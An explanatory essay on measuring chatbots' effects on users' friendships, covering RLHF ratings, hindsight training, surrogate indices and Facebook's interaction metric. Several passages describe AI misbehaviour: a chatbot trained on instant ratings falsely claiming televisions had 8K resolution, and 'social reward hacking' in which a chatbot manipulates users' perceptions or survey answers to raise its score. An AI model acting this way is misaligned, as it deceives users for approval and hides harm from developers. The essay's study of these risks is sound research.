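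The three judges all gave different ratings in only about 1.57% of judgments, but this doesn't necessarily mean they agreed strongly. If 88% of ratings were low, 8% medium and 4% high, three judges rating at random in those proportions would all differ just 1.7% of the time (6 × 0.88 × 0.08 × 0.04). A better check would be how often the judges agree on the replies that at least one of them rates high.

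### How a chatbot can pass while its users phone their friends less

Even perfect agreement among judges would not show what users do after reading a reply. In an invented example, 1,000 people each have four lonely evenings a month and, without a chatbot, phone a friend on two of them.

Now they write to a chatbot first. Chatbot A always gives a reply like the one the Model Spec approves for the lonely user, saying it is sorry to hear that and offering to talk about whatever is on their mind. They chat for 15 minutes and feel better, as people did with Jessie, so they phone a friend on only one evening. Chatbot B is duller, and in one of every 50 replies it breaks the policy by declaring a special bond. People give up after three minutes and phone their friends as often as before.

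| | No chatbot | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies | – | 100% | 98% |
| Chatbot use per person each month | – | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Calls to friends each month, all users | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

A developer who tested only replies would release Chatbot A. Its usage records would raise no concern either, because people use it for only an hour a month and don't declare love to it. The developer could find the problem only by comparing the calls with those of a group without a chatbot.

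The developer could require Chatbot A to recommend phoning a friend. Its replies would then look even better, but people might ignore the advice because they already feel better. The only way to find out would be to count the calls they make. Practical requests are even harder to assess, since no test of emotional reliance would flag a recipe, even if the user would otherwise have called a relative for it.

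### Who measures users' lives

No AI company appears to publish regular figures on its users' loneliness, time with friends or satisfaction with relationships. OpenAI has come closest by running the four-week trial with MIT and helping to fund the deactivation trial. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI's head of model behavior promised more tests of emotional impact, more social science research and openness about the results. The system cards partly fulfill the first promise. The other two would require tracking people's lives outside their chats, preferably before and after a major product change.

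In 2025, Phang and colleagues raised two open questions: whether any measure taken from individual conversations would predict a chatbot's longer-term effects on people, and whether researchers could also measure its effects on people's relationships with each other. A company could start to answer them by inviting a random sample of users to report their social contact every few months and, with their permission, comparing the answers with its test scores.

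Outside researchers have trouble doing this work because the companies hold the records. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the small number of studies on users of companion apps to limited access to data. As a workaround, the researchers had 110 people who already had an AI companion talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, participants' views of the chatbot had moved significantly closer to their views of their own companions. A laboratory chatbot may therefore be a reasonable substitute for studying how people perceive companions, but it can't show how years with a particular companion have affected someone's marriage.

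Researchers can also ask users to share their own data, as Zhang et al. and Zhao et al. did, but people with the most embarrassing conversations are probably the least willing to share them.

California and New York regulate companion chatbots, but neither state's law requires companies to report anything about users' relationships. California's SB 243, as signed in October 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires such procedures and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, but no annual report. California's referral counts will be hard to interpret, because they could rise if more users are in danger,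 if a company gets better at noticing them, or if its product becomes more popular.

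## How a relational outcome could become a training target

A company that measured its users' friendships could train its chatbot on the results, refuse to release a version that did badly, or check after a release whether the new version had done harm. All three uses can make the measurement less reliable, because developers and models in training adapt to whatever counts as success.

### How chatbots learn from ratings

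Companies shape a chatbot's manner largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually takes three steps:

1. A person, or a language model standing in for one, compares two replies and picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving every reply a score.
3. They adjust the chatbot many times over, so that it becomes more likely to write replies that score well.

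The scores typically satisfy

chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)),

so a reply that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his sister no longer answers his calls. Reply A assures him that he did nothing wrong, and reply B suggests asking her what upset her. A rater picks one within a minute, before anyone knows whether the two will be speaking again next spring. Waiting until spring would hardly help. By then he may have read two thousand replies, his sister may have had a baby, and the company will probably have replaced the model. Nobody could work out how much reply A had helped or harmed the relationship.

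Quick ratings are a problem partly because raters can't foresee the consequences of advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the chatbot can also influence what raters predict. A reply that leaves the man certain his sister will come round seems more helpful than one that leaves him in doubt, even if she never calls. Training on such ratings favors replies that raise people's hopes. Early ratings can also mislead about the chatbot's own appeal. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the lead of the warm versions shrank within a month.

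### Rating advice after seeing where it led

Liang and colleagues tested a way to give raters hindsight. They trained small open models to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing the shopper. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. In ordinary training, the shopper rated the advice immediately. In the alternative, the shopper rated it only after choosing a product and seeing a language model's simulation of what happened next. For example, the shopper might discover that a new television lacked the 8K resolution they needed.

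When chatbots were trained on instant ratings, satisfaction rose during training while shoppers' choices became worse than buying nothing. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Two hundred people then shopped with the finished models. Right after the advice, they rated the models trained on instant ratings 3.74 out of 5 and those trained on hindsight ratings 3.69. Once they knew whether their purchase met their requirements, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The share who regretted their decision was 64% with the instant-rating models and 23% with the hindsight models.

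Instant approval can therefore hide a large difference in outcomes. The remedy is harder to apply to relationships, though. A simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but it can't look up whether a user's sister will forgive them. A language model would have to play the sister, and the *Rehearsal* paper on simulated conflict found that models in such roles became agreeable within a few messages. A chatbot trained with such an agreeable simulated sister would learn that almost any approach works.

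Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture long processes with many stages. Hindsight training probably suits advice whose results show quickly, such as how to open a difficult conversation. Developers could test the simulator by asking some real users, a week after they received advice, how the conversation went.

### Six things a company could measure

For slower outcomes, a company would need information about people's actual lives. The table compares six candidates, with rough judgments of how soon each could show a change and how a chatbot or its developers might improve the number without improving anyone's relationships.

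| Measure | Delay | Cost | Easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness score | Weeks | Low | Cheer people up just before the survey |
| Time with people | Days to weeks | Low for daily reports, higher for phone records | Nag people to go out, or become unpleasant to use |
| Satisfaction with social life | Weeks | Low | Talk people into expecting less of their friends |
| Conflict repair | Days to months | Moderate, since it needs both people | Tell everybody to apologize |
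| Skill with a real partner | Weeks to months | High, since raters must score conversations | Teach the phrases on the scoring sheet |
| Willingness to seek human help | Days to weeks | Low | End every reply with "talk to a friend" |

Loneliness is close to what people care about, but survey questions would have to ask specifically about human company. A survey given right after a conversation would mostly measure short-lived relief, like that in the study of Jessie.

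Time with people is harder to distort, at least if phone records back up the self-reports. It also responds quickly. In the deactivation trial, the number of people participants met each day changed within two weeks. But more time isn't always better. For example, a woman with a controlling partner may need to spend less time with him.

Satisfaction can show harm that time spent socializing misses, as it did in the three-week trial of flattering chatbots by Ibrahim and colleagues. It may also be the better early signal. Zhao and colleagues examined whether changes one week into the break from AI accounted for lower loneliness at the end of it. Satisfaction accounted for 0.054 SD of a total effect of about 0.10 SD, and time spent socializing accounted for 0.025 SD. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the increase in satisfaction narrowly missed statistical significance.

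Conflict repair is the measure closest to what many users ask a chatbot about. An intention to apologize isn't always a good sign, so it would be better to ask both people a month later whether they have settled the quarrel and whether each thinks the outcome was fair. But many users would refuse to put a company in touch with someone they had just fallen out with.

A recorded conversation with another person is the most convincing test of skill, because the chatbot isn't there to help. It costs too much for routine testing, though a company could afford it for a few hundred people a year. A chatbot could still coach people for the test. The trial of Noora, for example, tested people on remarks much like those they had practiced.

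A drop in people's willingness to seek human help could be the earliest warning. In Ibrahim's trial, people who used the flattering chatbot were more inclined to ask AI for advice from early on, and the difference lasted all three weeks. The survey question should cover only personal problems, because someone who stops asking his brother about tax forms may have found a better source. Asking people whom they turned to last week would be more reliable than asking whom they would turn to.

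None of the six would be enough on its own, since each is slow, expensive or easy to game. A company that measured several would have to decide how much each should count.

### Predicting a year from two weeks

Medical researchers often can't wait to see how long patients live, so they use a surrogate outcome, such as the size of a tumor. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such measures into one prediction. For a chatbot, the method would work like this:

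1. Collect past data on people whose short-term signals and later relationships are both known, and fit a model that predicts the later outcome from the signals.
2. Randomly assign new people to the current chatbot or a new version, and measure only the short-term signals.
3. Calculate each person's predicted outcome and compare the averages of the two groups.

In symbols, with S for a person's short-term signals and X for characteristics measured before the experiment,

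index(S, X) = expected later outcome among people in the past data with the same S and X

predicted effect = average index with the new version − average index with the current one.

If the relationships are linear, this means multiplying the new version's effect on each signal by that signal's weight in the past data and adding up the results.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training program with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and built an index from three other sites. Using six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index gave an estimate close to the program's true long-term effect on employment. The estimate's standard error was also 35% smaller than that of direct measurement, which is equivalent to having about 2.4 times as many people.

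In an invented example, a company has followed 20,000 users for a year and asked each user and one of their friends to rate how close the two are. It then tests two candidate models on randomly chosen users for two weeks. Model A is more flattering than the current model, and model B more often raises the other person's point of view. Effects are in standard deviations (SD), compared with the current model.

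| | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that users approve of | – | 86% | 81% |
| Effect on time with people | 0.30 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Effect on social satisfaction | 0.25 | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| Effect on asking people for help with personal problems | 0.20 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Predicted effect on closeness after a year | | −0.066 | +0.024 |

For model A, the prediction is 0.30 × −0.02 + 0.25 × −0.12 + 0.20 × −0.15 = −0.066. A company would release model A if it went by approval and model B if it went by the index. The index ranking doesn't depend on the exact weights because model B does better on all three signals, but the weights could change the ranking if the signals disagreed.

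### When the prediction goes wrong

The method relies on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Nothing except chance, or characteristics the researchers have measured, determines who gets which version. Random assignment takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy.** Once we know a person's short-term signals and starting characteristics, knowing which version they used tells us nothing more about the later outcome.
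- **Comparability.** The same signals lead to the same later outcome, on average, in the past data and in the new experiment.

Surrogacy fails if a chatbot affects relationships in ways the signals miss. Say model B is so good at practical tasks that people stop phoning relatives for recipes, and this lowers closeness by 0.04 SD over the year. The two-week signals would miss this because the calls were short and the question about help covered only personal problems. The true effect would be 0.024 − 0.04 = −0.016 SD, a small harm instead of a small benefit.

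Surrogacy also fails if something unmeasured affects both the signals and the outcome. Sociable people see more of others this month and have closer friends next year, so a naive index would attribute to time with people an effect that is partly due to temperament. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that ignoring such causes leads to overestimates of long-term effects. In the example, if half of each weight came from temperament, model A's predicted harm would be only 0.033 SD. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for cases where such causes remain unmeasured, but it doesn't provide the missing data on friendships.

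Comparability is the assumption a chatbot company would most easily break. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who learns from informative advertisements that clicks predict purchases, then switches to clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Similarly, a new model that mentions friends in every reply might change what people say about seeking help without changing whom they call. Using several signals reduces the problem because it is harder to improve all of them without improving the outcome they are meant to predict.

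Technology companies have more experience with such predictions than anyone else. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that conclusions from 14 days of Netflix data agreed with conclusions from 63 days about 95% of the time. Such agreement is easier to reach when many changes make no detectable difference. The 14-day data identified only 79% by one count, and 65% by another, of the changes that the 63-day results favored.

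*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants thought that an effect seldom changes direction between the short and the long run. But they were mostly comparing early and later use of the same product, so their view is less reassuring about effects on friendships. Several of the exceptions involve quality. When Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Flattery could well follow the same pattern, pleasing people at first and disappointing them later.

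The experts preferred to learn the weights from experiments rather than from observing users. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, estimates made without random assignment were often biased and sometimes pointed in the wrong direction. But learning weights from experiments requires at least as many long experiments as there are signals, and many more if the weights are to be precise. Research on chatbots and friendship has no such set of experiments. Even the year-long survey by Zhang and colleagues could not supply good weights, because it did not ask about time with other people until the questionnaire that measured final well-being.

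Athey and colleagues suggest building a "library" of indices that researchers have checked against long-term results. Chatbot companies could start such a library more easily than universities. According to Sigerson and colleagues, large platforms run 10,000 or more experiments a year, and even a few long-running ones would show whether an index can be trusted.

### What happened when Facebook rewarded social interaction

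Facebook has already tried to steer a product used by billions toward better relationships. Fortune (2018) reported that in January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told its product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and help people have "more meaningful social interactions". Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, said the aim was for people to connect more with each other and spend less time "consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with others, and expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

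*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to reconstruct what followed. Facebook had a second motive, since comments, likes and reshares had been falling and the company feared that people would eventually leave. It measured success by giving one point for a like, five for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. It then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

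A comment earned its points whether it was kind or furious. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all of them counted as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes before the multipliers. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that the system rewarded divisive posts. A Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that it had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80% because of the change.

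Some of the intended benefits appeared. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and people found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant ones. But in surveys that summer, many users felt their feeds had become worse. The points also helped the business, because the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day.

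That made the formula hard to correct. Facebook's staff found that false content spread less when they stopped favoring posts likely to attract long chains of reshares and comments, and the company made this change for political and health information in 2020. When staff proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction score, which had been introduced to improve people's relationships.

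It is less certain how much angrier the formula made Facebook. A Facebook spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said some had been growing for decades. BuzzFeed and the political parties also had an interest in blaming the algorithm. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025), a study of Facebook news posts in six countries, found that negative posts were shared about as much as others but attracted fewer reactions and comments, though results varied widely between outlets. But *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) cites several leaked Facebook analyses in which the political and health posts that drew the most engagement were of low quality. These findings are compatible, since the typical negative post may get little engagement while a few divisive ones get a great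 deal.

Facebook's example is relevant to chatbots regardless of how much anger there was. Facebook counted interactions because it could count them quickly, and Hagey and Horwitz describe no measurement of whether anyone's friendships improved. Publishers and political parties took months to learn what the formula rewarded. Training could adapt a chatbot to its scoring formula much faster, because the training procedure searches for whatever raises the score.

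### A reward in training

To use the index as a reward, developers would need a score for every reply, rather than one for every person after two weeks. They could train a reward model to estimate, from the text of a conversation, how the user's index would change. The chatbot would then learn from a prediction of the index, which is itself a prediction, and it would be rewarded for any reply that the reward model mistakenly scored highly.

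One danger of basing the reward on surveys is that the chatbot learns to coax good answers from people. It might remark every evening on how many good friends the user seems to have, and the user may come to believe it, or at least say so, without seeing anyone. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of behavior social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions to satisfy its short-term objective at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Its examples of such objectives include longer conversations and better ratings, but a chatbot could manipulate answers to a survey about friends in the same way.

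The chatbot might also learn to push people away. Curt replies would send many users back to their friends and raise the average time spent with people, but they would only remove a source of comfort for users with no friends. Developers could partly guard against this by scoring isolated users separately. They could partly guard against coaxing by relying on reports from friends and by keeping some measures out of training. If the training score rose while the withheld measures stayed flat, developers would know that the chatbot had learned to raise the score without improving the outcome it was meant to track.

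Some evidence suggests that optimizing for a surrogate index can work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, a 2020 study of customer revenue, compared policies for choosing which customers to target. It found value in a policy that used an index predicting 18-month revenue, while a policy that directly maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. But a chatbot can write anything, so it has many more ways to exploit an error in the index than a targeting policy, which has few options.

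Using a relational outcome as a reward would also require the most intrusive data. The reward model would have to learn from the conversations and social lives of very many people, including friends who never agreed to take part.

### A limit on releases

A company could instead leave the index out of training and use it only to stop a harmful release. It would train the model as usual, then run a two-week trial and hold the release if it could not rule out a harm larger than some limit. With a limit of 0.05 SD, model A from the example would almost certainly fail, since its predicted effect is −0.066.

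If the limit applies directly to a questionnaire score, a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of passing a harmless model requires

people per group ≈ 12.4 × (1 − r²) ÷ limit².

With a correlation of 0.8 between starting and final scores, a limit of 0.05 SD requires about 1,800 people per group. That would be a large trial for a university but a small one for OpenAI, since 3,600 volunteers are about one in every 220,000 of its weekly users. Using volunteers also eases the privacy problem, because the company would not need to monitor everyone's social life, and an independent group could collect the answers and share only the averages. Volunteers would still differ from other users.

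A measure used as a limit is less likely to be gamed than one used as a reward, because the chatbot isn't trained on the limit. Developers can still game a limit by testing new versions until one passes. If a version exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a team that tests 20 such versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). To prevent this, the company would have to count every attempt and test each version on new people.

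The commercial objection is more serious. Companies earn money when people use their products, and more than half the participants in Ibrahim's choice experiment picked the flattering chatbot. A company that held back model A might lose users to a competitor that released something similar. In the longer term, a company's interests sometimes coincide with its users'. Facebook found that sending only relevant notifications reduced time spent at first but had increased it after a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. But those users came back to Facebook, while someone whom a chatbot helps to make up with his sister may need the chatbot less. A company would therefore be tempted to set the limit so loosely that no model fails, which is a good argument for having a regulator or another outside body set it for all companies.

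### A randomized check after release

Only a longer experiment can show whether the index was right. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". When a company releases a new version, it could keep a small random share of willing users on the old one for six months or a year, then compare the two groups' friendships, ideally with reports from friends as well. This is feasible, since at least seven platforms have tested single features for three months or more, and Facebook's notification experiment ran for over a year.

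The check comes too late for anyone the new version has already harmed, but the company would use the results to correct the weights for the next release. It would have to survey people who had stopped using the chatbot as well as current users. Otherwise it would miss both those who no longer needed the chatbot and those who had been put off by it. The company would also have to account for further updates, because if the new version changes every month, the experiment measures the combined effect of all the changes, and nobody can tell which one mattered.

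Comparing two versions of an AI can't reveal a harm that both cause, so a company would occasionally need to include a comparison group that uses AI less, such as people paid to take a break from it.

Little is known about the right weights, so it is sensible to start with a post-release check. After a few rounds, its results could justify a limit on releases. The index should not be used as a reward until several long experiments have shown that versions with better scores leave people with better relationships. Even then, the checks would have to continue, because training on the index could break the link between scores and relationships.

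### Who decides how social a person should be

Any such target takes a position on how people ought to live. A man who is happy with two friends and evenings alone might reasonably object to a chatbot that keeps encouraging him to meet people. Deferring to users' preferences may not avoid this problem, since Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue that those preferences are not independent of the chatbot. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human goals, usually treats the goals as fixed in advance, but in a long relationship the chatbot influences both what people want and how they judge what they get. The researchers propose "socioaffective alignment", which means judging an AI by how it affects a person's psychology and social life over time as well as by how well it satisfies their current wishes.

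The proposal describes three dilemmas: whether to serve a person's present wishes or their future good, how to tell a person's own choices from ones the AI has brought about, and how to weigh good AI companionship against the need for human connection. It offers no formula for resolving them, but suggests looking for patterns that users would not endorse if they were aware of them, and sometimes adding friction so that people don't lose abilities by handing everything over to AI.

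A company could ask people what they want from their social lives before they start using a new version. A man with two friends might want to keep both, while a student might want to make new ones. Researchers would then score each person against their original goal, which the new version could not have influenced. People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, so the company should ask again later. If people randomly assigned to the new version lowered their goals more than people assigned to the old one, researchers could attribute the difference to the chatbot, but they would not know whether those people had good reasons or had just given up.

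A limit is also less paternalistic than a reward. A reward for time with people would push everyone toward more of it, including those who have enough. A limit requires only that a new version not leave people further from the social lives they said they wanted, so the man could go on spending his evenings alone.
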